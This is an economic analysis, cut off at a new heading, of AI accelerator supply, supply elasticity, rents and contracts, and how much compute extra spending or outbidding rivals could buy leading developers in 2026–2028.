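Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 accelerators to sell, and customers would buy exactly 100,000 at $50,000 each or 150,000 at $35,000. If Nvidia charges $35,000, orders for 50,000 chips go unfilled, and the buyers who get chips pay $1.5 billion less in total than they would have at $50,000.

The low price doesn't necessarily make compute cheaper for AI developers. A cloud provider that buys chips for $35,000 can still rent them out at rates that reflect their $50,000 value. This helps explain why rents rose by 40% while Nvidia's prices barely changed. Companies that already had chips or were near the front of the queue gained much of the money that Nvidia could have charged.

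Scarce chips often go to whoever commits first rather than whoever offers the highest price. In March 2026 Patel said that the Blackwell capacity due to come online that quarter at CoreWeave and Oracle was already sold. More than 98% of CoreWeave's compute was on contracts of over three years, so it couldn't raise the price of that compute when the market changed. Developers with these contracts kept their old prices, while a competitor whose contract had just expired paid the new ones.

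Sellers can also choose which customers to supply. TSMC, for example, can favour steady customers and those who commit to orders they cannot cancel. Smaller buyers often had to search for what was left. SemiAnalysis, which helps developers find chips to rent, compared finding them in spring 2026 to trying to buy drugs.

Queues encourage customers to order too much. A developer that needs 10,000 chips and expects to receive half its order has a reason to ask for 20,000. If the shortage eases, it may get them all and have 10,000 to spare. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes brokers' accounts of something similar. Surplus chips can therefore appear suddenly when buyers stop worrying about supply.

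### Could compute become ten times dearer?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Dylan Patel's podcast interview, argued in mid-2026 that compute could become ten or more times as expensive. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while leading developers' compute has been growing about threefold. If both trends continue for another year, each unit of compute must bring in about 3.3 times as much revenue.
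2. Developers could use more of their compute to serve customers and less to train models. But roughly half already serves customers, and developers don't want to stop training.
3. They could increase their margins. At an 80% margin, revenue is five times the cost of compute. Making it 3.3 times higher again would take a margin of 94%, which competitors would probably undercut.
4. Much of the extra revenue must therefore go to the owners of compute, as higher rents.
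5. Supply can't grow fast enough to prevent this. Compute triples each year because chips improve (1.4 times), new factories open (1.2 times) and AI takes wafers from other products (1.8 times). AI's share of 3 nm wafers will reach 86% by the end of 2027, so the last factor will soon run out.
6. Rents have a lot of room to rise. If an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it would be worth over $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour.

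Dwarkesh Patel puts the last figure at 15 times the rent at the time. It is about ten times the $2.95 of late November.

The supply premise is fairly well supported. When AI already uses 86% of 3 nm wafers, taking the rest increases its supply by only 16%, and the other two factors give growth of about 1.7 times a year. ASML's latest plans would increase the number of EUV tools by about a quarter each year, so the yearly growth factor of 1.2 for new factories may be slightly too low.

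The revenue premise is weaker. Even if revenue grows tenfold again and margins don't change, rents would rise 3.3 times, not tenfold. The larger figure depends on AI that can replace a software engineer while running on a single H100. The price war and slower spending growth also suggest that revenue may not grow tenfold again.

Also, an H100's rent depends on the least valuable job that still gets a chip, not on what the chip could earn at its best task. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total triples in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach 180 million. At $250,000 a year each, they would rent for $45 trillion, or around 40% of the world's current economic output. Dwarkesh Patel answers this kind of objection by arguing that skilled workers create new demand as well as filling existing demand, so a large increase in their number need not lower their wages. That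 may be true over decades, but the economy would have to find valuable work for these chips within about two years.

Customers would also look for substitutes, such as smaller or cheaper models, and companies that make little money per chip, such as makers of AI videos, would stop renting. Both changes would free chips for other users and limit the rise in rents. The effect of better software is less certain. It increases the output of every chip, which raises rents if customers respond to cheaper tokens by spending more in total, but lowers them if they spend less.

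Past predictions of scarcity are also a reason for caution. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. Ehrlich lost, partly because high prices encouraged producers to find more and users to find alternatives. He would have won in some other decades, though, and opening a mine may be easier than expanding the chip industry. H100 rents fell from about $2 in 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, even though TSMC's packaging lines were nearly full for part of that time. The shortage of new chips did not keep rents up until AI agents increased demand.

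Cloud providers don't seem to expect hourly rents to rise tenfold, since they are signing five-year contracts for less than half of what short contracts pay. They could be wrong, since Patel thought in March that only OpenAI and Anthropic fully expected chips to become more valuable. But most compute is already on long contracts, so even a very large rise in hourly rents would at first affect only the small share still for sale.

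## If AI spending doubled next year, how much more compute would there be?

If the AI industry spent twice as much as planned next year, the extra money would probably add only 5–20% to the compute it gets that year. By the third year, the gain might reach 25–50%. New compute would grow quickly either way, because better chips and new production lines are already coming. That growth is hard to separate from what the extra money adds.

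### How a doubling divides between chips and prices

Supply elasticity determines the split. Suppose the quantity of compute that sellers supply varies as the price to the power e, where e is the elasticity. Spending is price times quantity, so it varies as the price to the power 1 + e. If spending grows by a factor of G, then:

- **Price** rises by a factor of G^(1/(1+e)).
- **Quantity** rises by a factor of G^(e/(1+e)).

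The two factors multiply to G. For a doubling, G is 2:

| Elasticity | Quantity | Price | Part of each extra $100 that only raises the price of compute buyers would have got anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1.00 | ×2.00 | $100 |
| 0.1 | ×1.07 | ×1.88 | $88 |
| 0.5 | ×1.26 | ×1.59 | $59 |
| 1 | ×1.41 | ×1.41 | $41 |
| 3 | ×1.68 | ×1.19 | $19 |
| Unlimited | ×2.00 | ×1.00 | $0 |

If AI spending doubled, buyers would get much less than twice the compute even with a supply elasticity of 3. The elasticity would have to be about 12 for them to get 90% more.

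The formula assumes that everyone pays the new price, so it overstates how quickly higher prices absorb the extra spending when many buyers have long contracts. It also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however much buyers order, but factories can usually raise output by a few per cent without much trouble and then produce hardly any more at any price.

### When sellers hold their prices

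Nvidia and TSMC barely raised their prices in early 2026, although many customers would have paid more. In that situation, customers who want to spend more have to wait for chips.

Suppose factories normally make 1 million accelerators a year and can make at most 1.1 million. Each accelerator sells for $40,000. Buyers' budgets then double from $40 billion to $80 billion. If the price stays the same, buyers spend $44 billion and the other $36 billion goes unspent.

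Completed sales would show spending and compute both rising by 10%, as if supply were perfectly elastic. The shortage would appear only in unfilled orders and higher rents. We therefore can't use sales figures to estimate how much compute the unspent money would have bought.

Companies may use money they can't yet spend on chips to prepare for later years, by buying land or paying deposits on power equipment. Their capex could then double while their compute grows by only 10%, even if chip prices don't rise.

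### Why a year's capex doesn't match a year's compute

In the March 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel about the gap between planned spending and new compute. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $600 billion that year, enough to rent nearly 50 gigawatts of compute for a year at $10–13 billion per gigawatt. But Dylan Patel expected the US to add only about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and some of that belonged to other companies.

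Most of this gap comes from comparing the cost of building capacity with the cost of renting it. A gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build, or four to five years' rent, so $600 billion would build only 12 gigawatts. Patel puts spending across the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion, enough for 20 gigawatts. The match with the US figure is partly coincidence, because companies pay for much of their capacity in a different year from when it opens.

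Some of a year's spending goes toward capacity that arrives later. Google, for example, has put down deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Likewise, companies had already paid for part of 2026's new capacity in 2025.

These delays matter most when spending changes suddenly. Suppose a company completes $100 billion of data centres every year and pays half the cost of each one a year before it opens. If it decides to double what it opens from next year onwards, its capex this year rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, but it gets no extra compute until next year.

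Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in use if chips start running one quarter after their sale, and 12 million if the delay is two quarters. Some of the delay comes from accounting, since Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud provider receives them. Installation can get faster, as it did at CoreWeave, where it took about three months in May 2025 but weeks by the end of the year.

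### Spending and compute since 2023

The combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen about 70% a year since early 2023, to nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

Compute has grown much less steadily. The computing power that chip designers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

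In 2025 new compute grew 2.7-fold, more than expected from the rise in spending. Capex rose 70%, and a dollar usually buys about 30% more computing power each year, so new compute should have grown about 2.2-fold.

Epoch AI's estimates of spending on the chips themselves show where the difference arose. The dollar figures here are sums of its quarterly estimates, in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on chips | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in new compute |
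|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $120 billion | ×3.1 | ×1.23 | ×3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | ×1.6 | ×1.91 | ×3.1 |

Chip spending grew at about the same rate as capex in 2025, so companies had not simply moved money from buildings to chips. Unexpectedly, compute per dollar nearly doubled.

The main reason was a new generation of chips. Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and the Blackwell GB200 provides about 1.8 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100. Before that, most spending went to H100s, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so compute per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024. Much of 2025's gain made up for slow progress the year before.

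The table shows 3.1-fold growth instead of 2.7-fold because it measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The GB300 scores higher than the GB200 on this measure because it is 1.5 times as fast on 4-bit numbers. The two chips are equally fast on 8-bit numbers, which H100e figures use. Counting them as equal lowers the 2025 gain in compute per dollar from 91% to about 68% and the growth in new compute to 2.7-fold. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink number formats further, so designers can't repeat the GB300's gain many times.

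The mix of products mattered less. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 rose from 2% of spending in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and by Epoch AI's figures they provide four to six times as much compute per dollar as an H100. Without those two chips, compute per dollar would still have risen by 81%.

Delays in payment can't explain much either. Even if this year's compute depends on last year's capex, that capex was also growing by about 70% a year.

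A longer record suggests that 2025 was unusual. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that in leading systems from 2019 to 2025, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Compute per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, close to the usual 30%.

### Does fast growth count against a tight limit?

Compute can grow quickly even when every factory is full, because the limit rises as new capacity opens. In 2025, packaging lines were almost full at the start of the year and HBM was almost sold out at the end, yet new compute grew 2.7-fold because TSMC and the memory makers were opening capacity they had ordered earlier.

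Production grew more than the number of accelerators did. In the first three quarters of 2025, designers sold about 7.7 million chips, only 29% more than in the same period of 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data. But each B200 has two logic dies, while an H100 has one, and more than twice as much memory as an H100. In 2025 as a whole, Nvidia used twice as many CoWoS wafers as in 2024 and nearly three times as much HBM. Per logic die, a B200 is only about 27% faster than an H100 on 8-bit operations.

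To estimate the elasticity from these figures, we would need to know how much supply would have grown without any change in price. Call that factor A. Quantity then grows by A^(1/(1+e)) × G^(e/(1+e)). With spending up 1.7-fold and compute up 2.7-fold, many combinations fit:

| Elasticity | Growth in supply at an unchanged price that would explain 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0 | ×2.7 |
| 0.5 | ×3.4 |
| 3 | ×11 |

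Compute got cheaper in 2025, which should have led suppliers to sell less. The higher the elasticity, the stronger that effect, and the more something else must have increased supply to outweigh it. An elasticity of 3 implies that, at the 2024 price, suppliers could have sold 11 times as much compute in 2025 as they did in 2024. That is hard to believe when HBM was nearly sold out. The growth in 2025 therefore fits a low elasticity better than a high one, although Nvidia's power to set its own prices makes any such calculation rough.

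The 2023 surge in demand is better evidence for elastic supply, because the supply chain responded within a year. Demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion in one financial year. Its quarterly chip sales rose from about 174,000 at the end of 2022 to 466,000 a year later. Because H100s were replacing older, slower chips, the computing power Nvidia sold rose almost sixfold.

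But AI was then a small customer. Even in 2025, accelerators used only about a tenth of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Packaging was scarce in 2023, but TSMC had so little capacity that a modest number of new machines could double it. AI now takes nearly all the HBM and much of the 3 nm capacity, so it can't grow in the same way.

Demand jumped again in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while chips' capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Rents and memory prices rose sharply. But Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, about the same as in 2025. Higher prices did not visibly speed up growth, though growth might have slowed without them.

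The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. A jump that large in three months must have come mostly from wafers and memory that Google and Broadcom had secured well before, so it is weak evidence of how supply responds to new spending.

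The closest thing to a direct estimate of the supply elasticity comes from memory chips. Micron's revenue rose 4.8-fold in the year to early September 2026, while its direct costs rose about 15%. If its output grew in line with those costs, prices rose 4.2-fold and the elasticity was about 0.1. If Micron also cut its cost per gigabyte by 12%, output grew by about 30% and the elasticity was 0.2. Both figures probably overstate Micron's response to higher prices, because it would have increased output somewhat anyway.

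### Better chips, new factories and other people's wafers

Dwarkesh Patel attributes threefold yearly growth to three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from wafers that used to go into other products. He doesn't explain how he derived these numbers, but each can be checked against other evidence.

The factor for better chips looks about right. A B200 is 27% faster per logic die than an H100, and Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell with the same number of large dies. Together, these gains make each die about 4.4 times as fast over roughly four years, or 1.45 times as fast each year. Designers settle most of this improvement years in advance, so doubling next year's spending would hardly change it.

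New factories also follow a schedule, and ASML's plans imply a factor slightly above 1.2 for them. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, up from about $40 billion in 2025. Most of the fabs this money pays for will open too late to affect chip supply in 2027.

This leaves wafers from other products as the factor that higher prices can change most within a year. It is also the one that will run out. A rise in AI's share of 3 nm wafers from 60% to the 86% that Dwarkesh Patel expects by the end of 2027 is an increase of 1.43 times, already less than 1.8. If it takes one year, growth would slow as follows:

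| Stage | Better chips | New factories | Wafers from other products | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent years | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | ×3.0 |
| AI's share rises from 60% to 86% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.43 | ×2.4 |
| AI takes the last 14% in one year | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.16 | ×2.0 |
| Afterwards | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | ×1.7 |

Growth in the total stock of compute would slow more gradually than growth in new sales. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time and then grow only 1.7-fold, the stock still doubles in the first year of the slowdown.

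Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* similarly projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. If we start from 25 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 and apply the last two factors in the table, we get about 315 gigawatts by the end of 2030, assuming the power that each wafer's chips draw stays the same.

### How phones and PCs give up capacity

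AI companies don't always have to outbid phone makers for wafers. According to Dylan Patel, Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 but was moving its chips to the newer 2 nm process, so TSMC could give the freed 3 nm capacity to AI designers. Those wafers came from other products, but they became available because TSMC had built new 2 nm lines, so the factors of 1.2 and 1.8 overlap.

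Higher memory prices also free some wafers. The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI has raised the price of all these kinds of memory. When memory costs more, phone makers must either accept lower profits or charge more and sell fewer phones. If they sell fewer phones, they need fewer processors, which leaves TSMC with more wafers for AI chips. Apple's long-term contracts delay this effect.

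The limit at the end of 2027 may be less strict than the 86% figure suggests. AI's share of 3 nm wafers is rising partly because Nvidia is moving its chips there from the 5 nm process. This frees 5 nm capacity for other customers to use or for TSMC to convert. AI chip designers can also move later to 2 nm, where most of the early capacity goes to phone chips.

Dylan Patel was more pessimistic in March, saying that no more capacity could be shifted from phones and PCs to AI. That is probably too strong, since Dwarkesh Patel cited Dylan's own forecast that Nvidia alone would have over 70% of 3 nm wafers by 2027. But it may be closer to the truth for memory, and extra wafers are of little use to AI chip designers without enough HBM to go with them.

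### How much would the extra money add?

Doubling this year's spending is different from doubling what companies already plan to spend. If capex were going to grow by 70% anyway, doubling it would mean spending only 18% more than expected. New compute might grow about 2.4-fold (second row of the table above), but nearly all of that growth would happen without the extra 18%. Under the range proposed here, the extra spending would add about 1–4%.

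Suppose instead that buyers spend twice what suppliers expected. A 5–20% gain in compute in the first year corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. This range is inferred from several pieces of indirect evidence.

The lower half of the range is based on how much more suppliers could provide when buyers asked. Dylan Patel says TSMC could offer Google only 5–10% more chips for 2026, and some of those may have been diverted from another customer. At Micron's elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, doubling spending would buy 7–12% more memory.

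The upper half of the range depends on taking more capacity from phones and PCs. If AI already has 86% of 3 nm wafers, the rest would support at most 16% more accelerators. Buyers might also pay to get chips installed sooner, which would increase the compute in use without new production. A gain much above 20% would require more wafers, packaging and memory, all within a year.

If the unsold servers reported in November 2026 turn out to be common, the first part of any extra spending would buy compute at close to the going price. Compute would then grow more in response to spending until buyers had used up the surplus.

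Over three years, suppliers can also open new packaging lines and upgrade fabs, but ASML would struggle to deliver many more EUV tools than it already plans. A gain of 25–50% by the third year implies an elasticity of about 0.5 to 1.4. This estimate is more speculative than the first-year range. The gain would also depend on whether buyers pay in advance and sign long contracts, since suppliers are unlikely to build much for a one-year surge.

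## Can one developer get more compute by outbidding the others?

For now, a single AI developer can get much more compute by paying more, because other buyers use most of the world's accelerators and some will give them up if the price is high enough. OpenAI and Anthropic used roughly a fifth of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and their compute can probably keep growing faster than total supply until about 2028. The industry as a whole can't expand this way, because most of the extra chips these two developers get come from other buyers.

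### Why supply looks elastic to one buyer

When one developer bids up the price, suppliers make slightly more chips and other buyers purchase fewer. If the developer is small, even a slight drop in everyone else's purchases frees a lot of chips compared with what it already has.

The table below shows what a buyer gets for doubling its spending while other buyers' demand stays the same. It assumes a supply elasticity of 0.2, which is within the first-year range estimated above for the whole industry. It also assumes that other buyers buy about 0.5% fewer chips for each 1% rise in price, a figure invented for this example.

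| Buyer's share of the market | Buyer's compute | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ×1.77 | +13% |
| 20% | ×1.62 | +24% |
| 50% | ×1.35 | +49% |
| 80% | ×1.19 | +68% |
| 100% (the whole industry) | ×1.12 | +78% |

A buyer with 10% of the market gets 77% more compute, and about two-thirds of the increase comes from other buyers. A buyer with 80% of the market gets only 19% more because it has few rivals left to outbid.

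### How much compute the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together used 20–30%, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta used about 15%. Combined, the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, image and video models, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts that people see online.

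Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute. The last two columns show each estimate as a share of all the compute in use, based on the earlier high and low estimates of 16 million and 12 million H100e.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
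| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** | **51%** |

If the low estimate is right, the five developers used about half of the total, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

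The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence, because the company disclosed its data centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips. An H100 and its share of the other computing equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so it needs about 830 watts per H100e. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI received the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling, which averages about 1,100 watts per H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives almost the same total, 1.64 million H100e.

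The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts also includes cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, in which case OpenAI had less compute.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is weaker evidence, especially when the memo compares the two companies. The figure also fits poorly with reported cloud spending. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper Trainium and TPU chips, which could explain the gap. The Trainium2 campus that Amazon built for Anthropic accounts for about 40% of the estimate, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

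The Google and Meta figures are the least certain. Google said about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that compute serves DeepMind's own models to business customers. Epoch AI relies on outside estimates that about half of Meta's compute went to recommender systems in mid-2025.

### How long the headroom lasts

Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly the leading developers could take up the rest of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

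The world total may be growing more slowly than that. The second row uses the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November:

| Growth in world compute | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 a year | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| ×2.6 a year | 20% | 31% | 47% | 73% | Over 100% | |

A fairly small change in world growth shortens the period by almost two years. The headroom also runs out sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX expand just as fast.

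The two companies would find it harder to get more compute long before they held 100% of it. Epoch AI points out that long contracts tie up much of the rest, and some of the companies using that compute earn a lot from it. Meta, for example, credited AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. It is unlikely to rent the chips behind those recommendations to a rival unless the price is very high.

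Once the leaders have taken what they can from others, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Quadrupling their compute every year would require the whole industry to quadruple the amount of compute it adds each year. Epoch AI suggests starting from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. If compute per dollar improves by the usual 30% a year, capex would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029. Even these figures assume that suppliers could make the chips without raising prices.

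Slower growth would not stop AI progress. Epoch AI notes that constant spending would still add to the stock of compute for years, that chips would keep improving, and that developers can train new models on the compute they already have.

### What late buyers pay

Anthropic needed compute quickly in 2026 because its revenue grew much faster than it had planned. In May it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of the newer Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud compute in 2025.

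Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The deal added nothing to the world's compute, since the chips were already running for xAI.

Google is also a customer. It reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, about twice the going hourly rate at the time. The two deals can be compared with ordinary H100 prices:

| Compute | Price per H100e-hour |
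|---|---|
| Anthropic's SpaceX contract, counting only Colossus 1 | $5.70 |
| Google's SpaceX contract | $4.40 |
| Highest H100 contracts that Patel had seen in early 2026 | $2.40 |
| Cost of providing an H100 | $1.40 |

The first figure is an upper limit, because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. If that part were as large as Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $2.85. Both companies are paying partly to have so many chips in one place, which a developer can't get by renting small batches from many providers.

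Buying compute late hurt Anthropic's results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing the company's amended prospectus, that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. Because the SpaceX contract has a 90-day exit clause, it could account for up to $3.75 billion of the short-term compute.

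Anthropic didn't say how much more it paid for short-term compute. If that compute cost 13% more than it would have on a multi-year contract, the extra cost would equal the whole loss. If it cost twice as much, the extra cost would be $2.5 billion.

A late buyer can find no more chips available at any price, as Google did when it tried to get more TPUs. On the March 2026 podcast, Patel said that Google had raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic, which bought a million TPUv7s. Google's own AI products then grew quickly in popularity, so it asked TSMC for more chips, but TSMC could not fill most of that late request before 2027.

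Those million chips supply about 2.3 million H100e, more than DeepMind's estimated total at the end of 2025. Patel says Google also had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a B200 costs about three times as much per H100e as a TPUv7. Google could still buy more compute, but at a much higher price than if it had ordered earlier.

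### The price of committing early

Early contracts are cheaper, but much of the capacity arrives later. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. That month it also agreed a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to Quartz (2026). Neither deal could provide all the compute Anthropic needed that summer, so it also paid SpaceX.

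Patel argues that OpenAI gained an advantage by signing five-year contracts early, while Anthropic deliberately ordered less than it thought it might need because it feared bankruptcy. But he says that for about four months, providers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised more money.

Anthropic's caution was reasonable when compute bought late cost only slightly more. Suppose a developer can reserve a chip now for $2 an hour, or wait and rent one for $2.40 if it needs one. Reserving is cheaper only if the chance of needing the chip is above 83%. If the late price is $4, that threshold falls to 50%. A developer that can rent out chips it doesn't need can safely reserve more, as long as rental prices don't fall.

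Anthropic has since made much larger compute commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic must pay some of these bills even if it uses less compute than it expected (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026), while its customers can leave at any time.

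The same fixed costs helped Anthropic when demand rose. Zinner reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from about 200% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already committed to.

### Can developers afford to keep bidding?

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

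These figures overstate how fast Anthropic's compute grew in 2026. Its spending rose 3.3-fold, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost twice the multi-year price, all of the third quarter's compute would have cost about $7.5 billion at the multi-year price. Compute would then have grown about 2.5-fold, assuming the first quarter included little short-term compute.

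If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold, it would reach about $100 billion over the following four quarters. The $70.7 billion already committed covers about 70% of that, so Anthropic would need new deals for the rest.

Lenders were willing to finance AI compute in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, so Anthropic doesn't need the cash up front. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

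Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't protect. Lenders of the protected debt also get repaid first, so Broadcom's promise explains only some of the difference in interest rates. Google gave similar support to the data centres.

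Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. That seems right for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but the evidence predates the autumn, when investors became more worried about AI debt. It also depends on support from Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling TPUs and may not back a developer that buys other chips.

Chips take time to arrive even when the money is in place. The lenders are paying out the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as each batch of systems is delivered. Good financing moves a developer up the queue, but TSMC and the memory makers still have to make the chips.

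### Moving compute from customers to training

A developer can also make a training run larger without getting more chips, by taking compute away from inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Stopping all inference would have doubled OpenAI's R&D compute and raised Anthropic's by about two-thirds. A developer can do this only once, and if its compute quadruples every year, a doubling equals six months of growth.

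A developer that turned customers away for lack of compute would lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of its compute bill went to inference, each dollar of inference compute brought in about $3.40. The same amount of compute would cost $2 at twice the normal price, so it is usually better to pay a late buyer's price than to lose those customers.

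That is an average, and some inference earns much less. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, so it could limit free use before limiting paying customers. But cuts can drive away paying customers too. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that outages and stricter limits at Anthropic pushed some business customers to competitors. Losing revenue makes it harder to pay for the next expansion.

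Developers can't move all of their inference compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the chips that serve Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to cloud customers, and the developers may have no control over those chips.

A developer could also make one training run much larger by postponing experiments, though it would then know less about how to train the model well. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

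### How long can training runs outgrow chip supply?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's compute in use at the end of 2025, assuming a total of 16 million H100e. Suppose they can raise this share to 60% before other users refuse to give up more. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute grows 2.6-fold, they reach that limit in autumn 2028. If the world's compute instead triples each year, they reach it in early 2030.

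The 60% limit is a guess, but the date isn't very sensitive to it. With a limit of 40%, the two companies would reach it between late 2027 and late 2028. Moving half of their inference compute to training would extend the period by about a year, but they would lose a lot of revenue.

Growth in world compute is more likely to slow than to speed up, because AI chip designers will soon have taken most of the advanced wafers that once went into phones and PCs. That favours the earlier dates. But the leaders' own growth may slow first, which would make the headroom last longer. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that its data-centre capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

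A leading developer's training runs can therefore probably grow faster than the world's chip supply through 2027 and for much of 2028. This requires the developer to keep getting chips that would otherwise go to others, which not every developer can do. If Google, Meta and SpaceX all keep their own chips for training, OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of compute to buy a year or more earlier.

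## Would lower margins give buyers more compute?

While factories are running at full capacity, lower margins would save buyers money but leave the industry with about the same amount of compute. Lower margins could add compute if suppliers had spare capacity or time to expand. Even then, halving Nvidia's markup would double the number of chips a dollar buys as a one-time gain.

### The compute-at-cost argument

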